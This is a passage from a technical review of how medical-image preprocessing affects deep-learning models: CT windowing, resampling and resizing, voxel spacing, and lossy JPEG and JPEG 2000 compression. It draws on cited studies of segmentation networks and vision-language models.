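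In 2025 experiments, Østmo and colleagues trained networks to outline liver tumours with windows of different widths and tested each network with its own window. The average Dice was 0.552 at a width of 2000, 0.628 at 500 and 0.634 at 169. Their algorithm has no step that rounds to 256 levels, so no grey levels were lost and the lowest score must come from the low contrast of the wide window. The experiments do not show how much effect 8-bit rounding would add, on CT or on radiographs. Measuring that would require keeping the window fixed and changing only the number of bits.

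The difference between the two narrower windows is small compared with the spread between training runs, which is about 0.08. In *Adaptive Hounsfield Scale Windowing in Computed Tomography Liver Segmentation* (Zakrzewski, Kwiatkowski and Cychnerski, 2024), a network adjusted its own window while it learned to outline the liver. It often settled on a wider range that contained the clinical windows. Developers therefore seem to have some freedom in choosing a window, as long as it isn't extremely wide.

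### Models that meet shifted intensities

In *Impact of train- and test-time Hounsfield unit window variation on CT segmentation*, Abboud and Kadoury (2023) varied the window level and width for models that outline liver lesions, and found that the window could have a significant effect during both training and testing. They also compared a model's outputs for the same scan under several windows, which let them estimate the model's uncertainty with little computation.

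Contrast-enhanced scans provide a natural version of the same test. Before many abdominal scans, staff inject a contrast agent that raises the liver's attenuation by 50 HU or more about a minute later. If the scan is mistimed or the patient responds unusually, the liver is darker or brighter than normal. For a model with a fixed window, the effect is similar to setting the window too high or too low, at least for the organs that take up the agent.

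*View It Like a Radiologist* (Østmo, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2023) proposed window shifting, which prepares networks for such variation by moving the window at random during training. The team trained networks on 131 contrast-enhanced scans from a public liver tumour dataset and tested them on two other collections. Compared with training that varied only the geometry of the images, window shifting raised Dice from 0.402 to 0.513 on scans from New York and from 0.366 to 0.532 on 27 scans from northern Norway. The usual nnU-Net brightness and contrast changes reached 0.483 and 0.522 on the same collections. Much of the benefit therefore came from varying the intensities at all, rather than from window shifting in particular.

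The 2025 version, random windowing, also varies the width. The base window has a level of 65 and a width of 169. For some of the training images, the software draws a new level between 12 and 130, a new width between 129 and 298, or both. It then clips the original HU values to that window and scales the result from 0 to 1. Liver at 110 HU appears at 0.77 in the base window. With the width unchanged, it appears at 0.38 when the level is 130 and at 1 (white) when the level is 12. The network therefore can't rely on one fixed brightness for liver, so it has to use the difference between the tumour and its surroundings. In clinical use, the pipeline always applies the base window.

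Østmo and colleagues trained 3D networks on the same public dataset and tested them on three others, of 303, 197 and 104 scans. They counted a scan as poorly timed if the liver's median value was below 89 or above 137 HU. The table gives the average Dice for liver tumours.

| Intensity changes in training | HepaticVessel: all / poorly timed | CRLM: all / poorly timed | HCC-TACE: all / poorly timed |
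|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.507 / 0.365 | 0.600 / 0.501 | 0.305 / 0.144 |
| nnU-Net's usual set | 0.544 / 0.431 | 0.606 / 0.528 | 0.373 / 0.303 |
| Random windowing | 0.566 / 0.450 | 0.617 / 0.546 | 0.393 / 0.333 |

Without intensity changes in training, Dice was 0.10 to 0.16 lower on poorly timed scans than on all scans. Random windowing narrowed this gap in every dataset but did not close it. On HepaticVessel, for example, the gap fell from 0.14 to 0.12. Some of the gap may be unrelated to brightness, since a poorly timed scan can also show less difference between tumour and liver. The HCC-TACE figures for poor timing come from only 16 scans.

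The advantage of shifting the window before clipping over changing the brightness afterwards also depends on the network. Østmo and colleagues tested each change separately on HepaticVessel. In a network that reads single slices, window shifting scored 0.513 and an ordinary brightness shift scored 0.455. In a three-dimensional network, the scores were 0.605 and 0.603.

Random windowing adds almost no computing time, because it replaces a step the pipeline already performs. Its main drawback is more false alarms. On the external test data, the share of real tumours that the network found rose from 0.735 to 0.785, but the share of its detections that were real fell from 0.624 to 0.597. The method also did poorly on some scans without contrast agent. Random windowing deliberately weakens the link between grey level and HU, which could matter for a task such as finding fresh blood, where the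 absolute value is a clue. A variant that changed only the clipping limits and kept the HU scale intact scored 0.527, compared with 0.565 for the full method and 0.507 with neither.

Training this way exposes a network to window levels from 53 HU below to 65 HU above the base level, which could cover a switch between two similar soft-tissue windows. A lung window is far outside the training range because its level is 665 HU lower and it is about nine times as wide. A missing rescale intercept is also far outside that range because it shifts every value by about 1000 HU.

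### Wide and narrow windows in a stroke contest

*Automatic Segmentation of Ischaemic Stroke Lesions Using Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Martínez Cegarra, Zapata Pérez and Martínez-Alajarín, 2026) reviews the results of the ISLES'24 contest, in which entrants predicted from CT scans taken on admission which brain tissue a stroke would eventually destroy. The winners clipped each type of image to its own clinical range and reached a Dice of 0.285. The second-placed team kept values from 0 to 100 HU on plain CT, a wider range than the usual stroke window of 0 to 80, and reached 0.263. The narrower window may not explain the difference.

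The teams also used different networks and input images, so the gap of 0.022 can't be attributed to the windows. The gap is also small compared with the variation between patients (standard deviations of 0.213 and 0.247). More importantly, each team tested its model with the same ranges it had used in training, so the scores don't show how a mismatch between training and deployment would affect performance.

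The winners also ran their own comparison, which Martínez Cegarra and colleagues summarise. Dice was 0.218 when the pipeline only standardised each image by its mean and standard deviation, and 0.310 when it used a separate range for each image type. Adding histogram equalisation, which spreads the grey levels more evenly, raised it to 0.318. This is better evidence that windowing helps a network learn, though the ranges applied to blood-flow maps as well as HU values.

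Martínez Cegarra and colleagues suggest that preprocessing quality matters at least as much as a more complex network. Their experiment can't establish this, because all three models used the same windowing and differed in the network and its training.

### How vision-language models take CT

The choice of window is more visible in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, because many of them can read only ordinary colour pictures. MedGemma 1.5, an open medical model from Google, uses the three colour channels for three windows. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's image encoder was trained on only 256 values per channel. The red channel shows −1024 to 1024 HU, which keeps everything from lung to dense bone visible. Green shows soft tissue, and blue shows the narrow range in which fresh blood differs from brain. The 28 HU difference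 between blood and grey matter spans 3 or 4 grey levels in red, 20 in green and 89 in blue.

Other systems also fill three channels but use different ranges. Minoccheri, Wittrup and colleagues (2026) adapted a general biomedical model to bowel scans in *Representation geometry shapes task performance in vision-language modeling for CT enterography*, and found that three windows of one slice worked better than adding slices from other directions. The table compares their channels with those of MedGemma 1.5 and *SliceWorld*. The last column gives the red, green and blue values for fat at −100 HU as whole numbers.

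| Model | Red (HU) | Green (HU) | Blue (HU) | Fat at −100 HU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 | −1024 to 1024 | −135 to 215 | 0 to 80 | 115, 25, 0 |
| *SliceWorld* | −1350 to 150 | −160 to 240 | −350 to 1150 | 212, 38, 42 |
| Minoccheri and colleagues | −150 to 250 | −1000 to 1000 | 0 to 500 | 31, 114, 0 |

The same fat is dark red in the first rendering, bright red in the second and dark green in the third.

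Some models use a single lung window, but not always the same one. *Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?* (Koser, Kirscher and colleagues, 2026) tested M3D-LaMed and Med3DVLM on scans in a window from −1350 to 150 HU. *When Can Test-Time Adaptation Help Zero-Shot CT Vision-Language Models?* (2026) gives the native window of another model, fVLM, as −1150 to 350 HU. Both windows are 1500 HU wide, but a scan prepared with the first is 34 grey levels brighter than the same scan prepared with the second, wherever neither window clips it. Erickson and Salehi instead sent each slice as two pictures, one in a lung window and one in a window for the centre of the chest, and named the windows in the accompanying text.

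For some models, it isn't clear which window would match the training data. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NV-Reason-CT*, note that M3D-LaMed's 120,092 pairs of CT images and texts came from Radiopaedia. Those images are JPEGs, and whoever made each one had already chosen its window, so a hospital that starts from HU values may have no single setting to copy.

Koser and colleagues inserted artificial nodules into 55 chest scans and asked seven models whether a nodule was present. Four of the models (both versions of M3D-LaMed, Med3DVLM and CT-CHAT) gave no consistent response, even to nodules 30 mm across. The nodules were still detectable in the prepared inputs, so windowing had not erased them. The study did not vary the window, however, so an unfamiliar rendering could still have contributed to the failures.

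Their results for faint nodules show why a window alone rarely explains a failure. A nodule at −700 HU in lung at −850 HU differs from its surroundings by about 25 grey levels in the lung window. In MedGemma 1.5's rendering, it differs by 19 levels in the red channel and by none in the other two, where both tissues are black. Only Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model that received the lung window, responded consistently to such nodules, and only when they were at least 20 mm in diameter. M3D-LaMed and Med3DVLM received the same window but did not respond.

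*XGLASS* (Glöckler and Ropinski, 2026) did change the rendering. It asked an earlier MedGemma model and another medical model, Lingshu, about single chest CT slices. The main experiment used a different window for each of the three colour channels, and a second version used one window, from −1024 to 1024 HU, for all three. The second version departs from MedGemma's training, because Google had used several windows for single CT slices in that model as well.

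Glöckler and Ropinski report that choosing the 30 most relevant slices in advance improved the answers with both renderings. Their scores for the second rendering, an F1 of 0.414 for MedGemma and 0.441 for Lingshu, are identical to those from the main experiment. Two such different renderings are unlikely to produce scores that match to three decimal places in both models, so the figures can't be used to measure how much the change of window mattered.

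## What does resizing or resampling an image do to a model?

Scans come in many sizes and voxel spacings, but a network usually takes only one size and spacing, so nearly every pipeline resamples the image onto a new grid at some point. Two pipelines that process grey levels identically can still use different grids or interpolation methods. The network then receives the same anatomy at a different size, shape or sharpness.

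### How software fills in a new grid

The software finds where the centre of each new pixel falls in the old image. That point is rarely the exact centre of an old pixel, so the software estimates a value from nearby pixels. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel. Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels, giving more weight to the closer ones. Trilinear interpolation, the equivalent for volumes, uses eight voxels. Cubic interpolation uses 16 pixels and gives some of the outer ones small negative weights, which keeps edges sharper.

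Interpolation with negative weights can produce values outside the range of the original image. If three brain voxels of 40 HU in a row are followed by bone at 1000 HU, linear interpolation gives 40 HU halfway between the second and third voxels. A common form of cubic interpolation, with weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16, gives −20 HU. This is black in a brain window from 0 to 80 HU, so the cubic image has a dark rim along the inside of the skull where the linear image has normal grey.

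Label maps, which record the structure each voxel belongs to, need different treatment because their numbers are arbitrary labels. Linear interpolation halfway between structures 3 and 5 gives 4, which is a different structure. Nearest-neighbour interpolation avoids this but leaves blocky outlines. Jena and colleagues adopted a compromise after seeing the choice of interpolation method shift a Dice score by about 0.10. They split the map into one mask per structure, interpolated each mask linearly, and gave every voxel the label with the highest value.

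### Why thin lines disappear when an image shrinks

Suppose a program shrinks an image to a quarter of its width, and the image contains a bright vertical line one pixel wide. Each new pixel covers four old ones, numbered 0 to 3 in the table, and its centre falls midway between pixels 1 and 2. Plain bilinear sampling averages those two and ignores pixels 0 and 3. The table shows how much of its contrast the line keeps at each position.

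| Method | Line at 0 | Line at 1 | Line at 2 | Line at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, copying pixel 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain bilinear | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plain cubic | −0.06 | 0.56 | 0.56 | −0.06 |
| Area averaging | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every method keeps a quarter of the line's contrast on average over the four positions, but only area averaging keeps a quarter at each position. Plain bilinear sampling loses the line at two positions and keeps half its contrast at the other two, so a hairline fracture could appear or disappear if the patient's hand lay one pixel further to the left. Plain cubic sampling turns the bright line slightly dark at two positions.

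Area averaging is a simple form of anti-aliasing, which smooths an image before shrinking it to remove detail too fine for the new grid. Without anti-aliasing, fine patterns can turn into coarse ones that don't exist. If stripes repeat every five pixels and the software keeps every fourth pixel, the samples fall at points 0, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of the stripe pattern before the sequence starts again. The stripes in the new image therefore repeat every 20 original pixels, which makes them look four times as wide as the real ones.

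Some libraries smooth an image automatically when they shrink it and others don't, even when the method has the same name. If a network's training images were shrunk by a factor of four with area averaging, one-pixel lines appear in them at a quarter of their original contrast. If the clinic's software uses bilinear sampling without smoothing, the same lines appear at half their original contrast or disappear.

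### Squeezed heads in an ultrasound study

Resizing can also change an image's proportions. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* trained a network five times on hospital ultrasound images and tested all five versions on images from a $1,350 handheld probe. Direct resizing, which squeezes each image to fit the network's input, gave an average error of 49.45 mm, or about 16% of the average head circumference (312 mm). Letterboxing, which keeps the proportions and fills the spare space with black, gave an average error of 16.59 mm.

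The network takes images 768 pixels wide and 512 high, but the handheld images are 987 wide and 1,424 high. Direct resizing shrinks the width to 78% and the height to 36%, so a round head becomes about 2.2 times as wide as it is tall. Letterboxing shrinks both to 36%, which leaves an image 355 pixels wide, and fills the other 413 columns with black padding. The head keeps its shape but covers fewer pixels than with direct resizing. A third method located the head in the letterboxed image, cropped around it at full resolution and ran the network again. This lowered the error only slightly, to 16.12 mm, so the lower resolution of letterboxing did little harm here.

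The network must have drawn the outlines of the squeezed heads wrongly. The software stretched each predicted outline back to the original proportions before measuring it, so an accurate outline would have given the right circumference. In training, the researchers had flipped, rotated and rescaled the images, but had not stretched them in one direction. Direct resizing made every measurement too small. It also made the five copies disagree, with a standard deviation of 12.03 mm in their average errors, compared with 0.57 mm for letterboxing.

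No test on the hospital images could have exposed the problem. The researchers had cropped them to 768 × 512, which already matches the network's input, so direct resizing and letterboxing produce identical arrays. The two methods differ only on images with other proportions, such as those from the new probe.

On hospital images the error was 2.34 mm. The researchers attribute about a third of the gap between hospital and handheld images to preprocessing and most of the rest to other causes, including the device, but that share depends on how the gap is measured. With direct resizing, which squeezes the image, the error on handheld images was 21 times the hospital figure. With a correct pipeline it was still 6.9 times the hospital figure. Squeezing therefore multiplied the error by about 3, so a third is fair on a logarithmic scale. In millimetres, squeezing accounts for 33 of the 47 mm gap,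 or 71%.

Some of that remaining error came from the reference measurement, which staff had made on a different machine. Against a manual tracing of the same handheld image, the error fell from 16.12 to 10.48 mm. For ten patients, the sonographer's own measurement of the handheld image differed from the hospital record by 14.38 mm on average, compared with 12.69 mm for the network's. These figures come from 18 patients at one clinic, and the person who traced the heads could see the hospital's value, which may have influenced the tracings.

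### Images that are too sharp or too small

A resized image can have the right proportions and still contain more or less detail than the training images. In *A Shared-Backbone Approach for Multi-Task MedMNIST Classification*, for example, the network trained on sharper images than those in the test set scored 0.568, compared with 0.733 when the training and test images matched.

The developers got no warning during training because their validation images came from the same sharp source as the training images, so the validation scores looked fine. The mismatch also affected the score more than the choices they were comparing. With matched images, the best scores of three pretrained networks ranged from 0.705 to 0.733, and changes to sampling and labelling during training moved the winning network's score by at most 0.014. The mismatched result came from an early experiment whose other settings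 may have differed a little, but score differences this small could not explain a gap of 0.165.

Chen, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Image Resolution on Biomedical Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested mismatches in both directions. They further trained Qwen2-VL, a general model that answers questions about images of any size, on biomedical images. They trained one version on images at their original size, another on reduced images, and a third on an equal mix. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of their seven datasets.

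| Training images | Test images | Cell microscopy | Cervical smears | Radiology (VQA-RAD) | Clinical images (SLAKE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 97.2 | 98.5 | 42.5 | 60.2 |
| Original | Reduced | 48.5 | 80.8 | 38.5 | 54.7 |
| Reduced | Reduced | 91.8 | 96.4 | 30.9 | 56.6 |
| Reduced | Original | 64.4 | 82.9 | 29.6 | 52.5 |
| Mixed | Original | 95.2 | 97.9 | 41.9 | 58.0 |
| Mixed | Reduced | 78.6 | 89.2 | 39.4 | 56.0 |

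Training and testing on reduced cell images lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while training on the originals and testing on reduced images lowered it by 48.7. When a model trained on reduced images was tested on the more detailed originals instead, its accuracy fell from 91.8% to 64.4%.

The effect was much smaller in radiology. When given reduced images, the model trained on originals lost 4 points on VQA-RAD and 5.5 on SLAKE. Training on reduced images made Qwen2-VL worse at VQA-RAD, where it had scored 39.3% on reduced images before any further training. That is why the model trained on originals still did better on these images than the model trained on reduced ones, a result that seems to contradict the case for matching. The study's largest losses came from microscopy, where the answer often depends on fine texture, so they are a poor guide to what would happen with radiographs.

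This may be partly because Qwen2-VL divides images into patches with a fixed number of pixels, so a reduced image yields fewer patches, each covering more of the cell. Chen and colleagues also enlarged reduced images back to their original size. Accuracy on the cell images was 93.1% with Lanczos interpolation, which is similar to cubic interpolation but draws on more pixels. On the same task, accuracy was 2.5 points higher with cubic interpolation than with bilinear. The paper doesn't make clear which version of the model was used in this test. If it was the one trained on original images, most of its drop to 48.5% came from the change in size rather than the lost detail.

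Training on a mix of sizes offered partial protection. At the original size, the mixed model stayed within about 2 points of the best result on all seven datasets. On reduced cell images, it reached 78.6%, above 48.5% but below the 91.8% from a model trained only on reduced images.

### Changes that did less damage

Some networks tolerate certain changes to the pixel grid fairly well. Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, tested a network that looks for breaks in the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. Their pipeline crops each radiograph to the bone and resizes the crop to 240 × 240 pixels. The network classified 92.0% of 640 unaltered images correctly.

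Lowering the resolution reduced accuracy more than any other geometric or pixel-value change tested. Shrinking the whole radiograph to a width of 1,000 pixels before cropping and resizing the bone lowered it to 86.7%. Accuracy was 81.7% at 600 pixels and 71.9% at 400. Even a width of 1,400 pixels, close to the original for many of the images, reduced accuracy by 2.6 points. The network was not retrained on low-resolution images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of lost detail that no training could make up for.

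Although the images were blurrier at a width of 400, the network found almost exactly as many fractures as before. However, the reported rates imply that it flagged about 155 of the 345 healthy wrists, instead of 25. A hospital that tracked only missed fractures would not notice this increase in false positives.

Lin and colleagues' conclusion that shifting the crop had minimal influence holds only for small shifts. Moving the edges of the crop by 5% of its size gave an accuracy of 90.2%, and moving its centre by up to 10% gave 89.5%. Moving the centre by up to 20%, which sometimes cut off part of the bone, lowered accuracy to 86.4%, about as much as shrinking the radiograph to 1,000 pixels did.

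Changing how the software converted 12-bit values to 8 bits left accuracy between 91.4% and 91.9%. But the two conversions produced nearly identical images, so the result is little evidence of how larger errors, such as a wrong window or an inverted grey scale, would affect accuracy. The few predictions that changed were already uncertain.

Screenshots combined several of these changes. With one viewer, accuracy was 86.3% on screenshots of 900 × 1,050 pixels and 82.8% on screenshots of 550 × 780 pixels. With another viewer, accuracy was 78.1% on screenshots 600 pixels wide, 3.6 points lower than on images resized to that width in the ordinary way. The viewer's scaling or display settings may explain the difference.

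Chest CT provides another case of apparent robustness. In *DALE-CT*, Damron, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) built networks that turn each slice into a list of features, which a small classifier combines to detect 18 abnormalities. They compared seven ways of preparing the slices, which varied in size from 144 to 512 pixels and in whether the image was cropped to the body. One also used overlapping tiles. AUPRC, a measure of how well a model finds true cases without raising false alarms, ranged only from 0.519 to 0.542, where 1 is perfect. Training may have helped, because it used random crops resized to fixed dimensions, which exposed the network to the same organs at many scales.

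But Damron and colleagues fitted a new classifier for each of the seven methods. A hospital that installs a finished product can't do that, so the narrow range doesn't show how the product would perform if the slice size changed. In their other experiment, which is closer to the hospital's situation, Damron and colleagues kept the classifier unchanged and removed slices from each scan until only one in eight remained. The score fell by at most 0.002.

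That result depends on the network processing one slice at a time. Removing slices leaves the others unchanged, and the classifier still has plenty to combine. A network that reads the whole volume at once would receive anatomy compressed eightfold in one direction. Removing slices also doesn't reproduce the effect of thick slices from the scanner, each of which blends the anatomy across its depth.

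### Voxel spacing

The proportions of a volume depend on both the number of voxels and the spacing recorded in the file's header. In a head CT with voxels of 0.42 × 0.42 × 5 mm, a round bleed 20 mm across covers about 48 × 48 × 4 voxels. After resampling to 1 mm in every direction, it covers 20 × 20 × 20. If the deployed pipeline skips the resampling, the network receives a flattened bleed that is more than twice as wide, in voxels, as it should be.

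The bleed's volume might not reveal the mistake. Each original voxel has a volume of 0.88 mm³, so software that assumes 1 mm³ overestimates the bleed by only 13%. A clinician could easily accept that volume, even though the shape the network received was badly distorted.

Software can also apply the spacings to the wrong axes, because some programs list them in the opposite order from the array's dimensions. A scan of 32 slices, each 512 × 512, should become roughly 160 × 215 × 215 voxels at 1 mm. With the order reversed, it becomes 13 × 215 × 2,560. Printing the dimensions at this point would reveal the error, but if the next step resizes every volume to a fixed cube, the final array has the expected shape.

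If a pipeline resizes every image to a fixed number of pixels without using the pixel spacing, a structure's size in pixels depends on the field of view. In an image resized to 256 pixels across, a 10 mm nodule spans about 10 pixels if the field of view is 250 mm wide and about 6 if it is 400 mm wide. A model trained this way needs examples that cover the fields of view used in the clinic.

### The LUMIR dispute

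Grid size and voxel spacing are easy to confuse, and both come up in a dispute over LUMIR, a 2024 contest in aligning one brain scan with another, a task called registration. Teams trained networks on T1-weighted MRI, a common type, and 12 submitted models for the final test. The organisers then ran the models on kinds of data the models had not been trained on. In *Beyond the LUMIR challenge* (2025), the organisers reported that the learned methods were the most accurate on this new data as well.

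Jena and colleagues re-evaluated one of the leading networks, VFA, and disagreed, partly because of resampling. The organisers had converted all the test scans to a spacing of 1 mm, so a test meant to cover unfamiliar resolutions included only the familiar one. When Jena and colleagues tried a set of very detailed scans at 0.6 mm, VFA failed visibly, running out of memory on a 48 GB graphics card. At 1 mm it ran and reached a Dice of 0.633, compared with 0.768 and 0.769 for two conventional methods, which adjust the alignment of each pair step by step without a trained network. The conventional methods also ran at 0.6 mm, where they scored 0.784 and 0.794.

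The critique also describes VFA as locked to a particular "voxel size" because it failed on scans with extra padding, though not on reoriented ones. The padded and cropped scans both had 1 mm spacing, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of spacing. The padded grid had about twice as many voxels, and the failure shows that the network depends on the dimensions of the grid or the empty margin around the head. Cropping improved the results on all four types of MRI tested, but the anatomy has to fit inside the cropped grid.

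On T1-weighted scans with fairly coarse brain labels, VFA came close to the two conventional methods, scoring 0.823 against their 0.836 and 0.830. It was also close to them on macaque brains. With a finer set of 133 labels, its score dropped to 0.595 while theirs stayed above 0.70. The organisers had used the same label set on scans from the same source and ranked the learned methods first. Jena and colleagues suspect that differences in preprocessing and label interpolation explain the contradiction, but they could not check because the organisers had not described their procedure in enough detail.

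Jena and colleagues have a stake in the outcome, since they wrote the software behind both conventional methods, but they have released their preparation and evaluation scripts so others can check their work. They presented the critique at a 2026 conference, and the contest organisers do not appear to have published a reply. When Learn2Reg (2025), the series that hosts LUMIR, announced its next contest, it repeated the claim that the earlier methods coped well with different contrasts and resolutions. The new contest adds harder tests, including high-field MRI and diseased brains, but the announcement doesn't address the objections about preprocessing. Running VFA on both groups' prepared versions of the same scans, and scoring the results with one method of label interpolation, would show how much of the disagreement came from preparing the images.

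## What is lost when images are exported with lossy compression?

Lossy compression keeps an image's dimensions but stores only an approximation of its pixel values. JPEG and JPEG 2000, the two methods commonly used for medical images, save space mainly by discarding fine, faint detail.

### How JPEG and JPEG 2000 work

JPEG software divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. In an 8-bit image, it subtracts 128 from every pixel to centre the values on zero. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from uniform grey to a fine checkerboard. The weight, or coefficient, of the pattern with u half-waves across and v half-waves down is

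F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x,y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

Here f(x,y) is the centred pixel value, the sum runs over all 64 pixels, and C is 1/√2 when its index is 0 and 1 otherwise. Almost no information is lost up to this point.

The loss comes from rounding. The software divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to the nearest whole number, which the decoder multiplies by the same step. The steps are larger for fine patterns, so most of those coefficients become 0, and long runs of zeros take up little space. Two decoders can also restore slightly different values from the same file.

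The quality setting scales the steps. With the table most JPEG software uses, the steps at quality 75 range from 5 for some coarse patterns to 61 for some fine ones. The step for uniform grey is 8, which corresponds to one grey level, so a block's average brightness changes by at most half a level.

Compression degrades small specks much more. On a uniform background, a single pixel 10 grey levels brighter than its surroundings adds less than 2.5 to every coefficient, which is under half the smallest step, so the speck disappears. If the pixel is 20 levels brighter and lies in the fourth row and fourth column of its block, two coefficients survive, but the speck is only 3 levels brighter than the background after decompression.

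At quality 20, the rounding steps are about five times as large, so neighbouring blocks can round to visibly different greys. *Technical Challenges of Enterprise Imaging* describes the damage in the same order, with detail blurring first and blockiness appearing at higher compression.

JPEG 2000 applies a wavelet transform to the whole image or to large tiles. The transform repeatedly splits the image into a half-size version and the detail needed to restore the full size. In the simplest wavelet, neighbouring pixels of 100 and 108 become an average of 104 and a difference of 8. If the difference is rounded to 0, both pixels are restored as 104. JPEG 2000 uses longer filters, but the effect is similar. Strong compression blurs the image and leaves ripples beside sharp edges, rather than the blocks left by JPEG. JPEG and JPEG 2000 also have lossless modes, so the format name isn't enough to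 tell whether the pixel values changed.

The European Society of Radiology's *Usability of irreversible image compression in radiological imaging* (2011) identifies the diagnostic tasks most at risk, including finding low-contrast lesions and judging fine detail or texture. Compression artefacts can also look like disease.

### Where compression enters

Scotland's national image archive has used compression for many years, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Application of the Records management code of practice to radiology record retention* (2025). The college suggests that hospitals consider compressing records more heavily as they age. A model might then receive different values from the same scan on the day of the examination and five years later. Hospitals also move their archives to new systems every few years. The European Society of Radiology warns that compressing an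 image at 10:1 with one method and then at 20:1 with another may give far worse quality than compressing the original once at 20:1.

Teleradiology services use lossy compression to send scans to remote readers faster. Many public datasets consist of JPEG files, and screenshots can add compression to images that the viewer has already scaled and windowed.

Pathology images often have no lossless original. *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning* notes that an uncompressed slide of 200,000 × 200,000 pixels would take up more than 120 gigabytes. Most systems therefore store slides as lossy JPEG or JPEG 2000 tiles.

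The DICOM header has fields for lossy compression, and the standard requires software to keep them even after decompressing the image (the American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM Technical Standard for Electronic Practice of Medical Imaging*). An exported picture has no such record. If someone converts a JPEG to PNG, a lossless format, the new file preserves the JPEG's errors exactly but doesn't indicate that the image was ever lossily compressed.

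### Exported chest CTs and their originals

Gill, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Gated CycleGAN with Frequency-Split Composition for Structure-Constrained Contrast-Like Enhancement*, worked with 93,133 chest CT slices that a Korean hospital had exported as JPEG or BMP images without recording the display window. For some scans they also had the DICOM originals, so they could recover the window by grid search. They rendered each original with many combinations of width (300 to 1600 HU) and level (−100 to 300 HU) and kept the combination that best matched the exported image.

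The hospital had exported scans of normal patients as lossless BMP files, and the best window reproduced these with a median error of 0.17 grey levels. It had exported scans of patients with pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung arteries, as JPEGs, and the error for these was 1.77 to 1.79 levels. Adding JPEG compression at quality 75 after the window reduced that error to 0.43, so most of the original discrepancy came from compression.

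The median error of 1.8 levels is small, equal to about 3 HU at the window used for most of the embolism exports (width 400, level 25). But the median is a poor measure of the error at edges and specks, where JPEG does the most damage.

The choice of window changed grey levels much more than JPEG compression did. Some normal scans had a window width of 525 and a level of 70. Tissue at 50 HU has a grey level of 143 in the embolism window and 118 in this window, a difference about 14 times the typical JPEG error. Because both the window and the file format differed between the two groups, a classifier trained directly on these exports could learn to recognise the export settings instead of the clot. Gill and colleagues avoided this when they tested an existing clot detector by re-rendering the normal scans with the embolism settings.

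A developer who has even a few originals can therefore work out how the exports were made and prepare DICOM files the same way for a model trained on exports. Preparing exports for a model trained on original values is harder. The clot detector was trained on Hounsfield units, and its pipeline keeps values from −195 to 305 HU, but the exports cover only −175 to 225 HU. Reversing the window assigns 225 HU to every voxel that was originally above 225 HU, including much of the contrast-filled blood that should stand out from a clot.

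The team also built an automatic check that flags images unlike the hospital's own exports. It passed 80% of slices from 24 outside scans rendered with the hospital's settings, but only 31% when the same scans were rendered with a window of width 700 and level 100. In a separate test at JPEG quality 12, it flagged every slice.

### How much compression can models tolerate?

Researchers usually report a compression ratio, the original size divided by the compressed size, but the same ratio can mean different amounts of damage. For a CT image with 12 meaningful bits in each 16-bit pixel, 10:1 leaves 1.2 bits per pixel if the software counts only the meaningful bits and 1.6 if it counts all of them. Empty background also compresses easily, so at the same ratio, an image with more background has more bits left for the anatomy.

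Jo, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of image compression on deep learning-based mammogram classification*, trained small networks to distinguish malignant mammograms from the rest and tested them at JPEG 2000 compression ratios up to 11,000:1. They paired each training ratio with each test ratio, which separates the effect of lost detail from the effect of a mismatch between training and test compression. The table shows part of their AUC results.

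| Training images | Tested on originals | 1,000:1 | 5,000:1 | 10,000:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 5,000:1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 10,000:1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The performance of a network trained on original images fell by 0.14 when it was tested on images compressed at 10,000:1. Training at that ratio recovered 0.08, so more than half of the loss came from the mismatch between training and test images. At 5,000:1, matched training eliminated the loss. Networks trained on compressed images also performed well on originals, and training on a mix of ratios improved results on the most compressed images.

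These ratios are far higher than those normally used, and the score covers all cancers together. A network could achieve this score by detecting large masses and still miss cancers visible only as tiny calcifications.

Kurmukov, Zavolovich and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Lossy Compression on 3D Medical Images Segmentation*, trained nnU-Net to outline abdominal organs on original CT scans and compressed only the test scans with JPEG 2000. Its Dice score was 0.971 at 2:1 compression, 0.969 at 20:1 and 0.946 at 50:1. A second network, Swin UNETR, scored 0.614 up to 20:1 and 0.603 at 50:1.

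In a separate experiment, a lower-resolution nnU-Net was both trained and tested on compressed scans. Dice fell from 0.87 without compression to 0.86 at 20:1, 0.80 at 50:1 and 0.74 at 100:1. Networks trained at ratios up to 20:1 also worked on less compressed scans without a drop in performance.

The two experiments can't show how much matched training helps, because they used different versions of the network. The paper doesn't explain why the two experiments' scores differ so much with little or no compression. Kurmukov and colleagues say that 20:1 compression did not affect results for small organs, but their results by organ are hard to trust. They report a Dice of 0.97 for the left adrenal gland, a tiny structure, and only 0.87 for the liver, which suggests that someone mixed up the labels.

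Pathology models seem to be more sensitive. In *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency*, Ji, Yook and colleagues (2026) trained four networks to outline lung tumours on slide images saved without further loss, then compressed only the test images. The table gives the networks' Dice scores.

| Ratio | SegFormer | U-Net with MobileNetV3 | U-Net with ResNet-18 | U-Net with ResNet-50 |
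|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.759 | 0.768 |
| 5:1 | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.759 | 0.768 |
| 10:1 | 0.800 | 0.811 | 0.745 | 0.757 |
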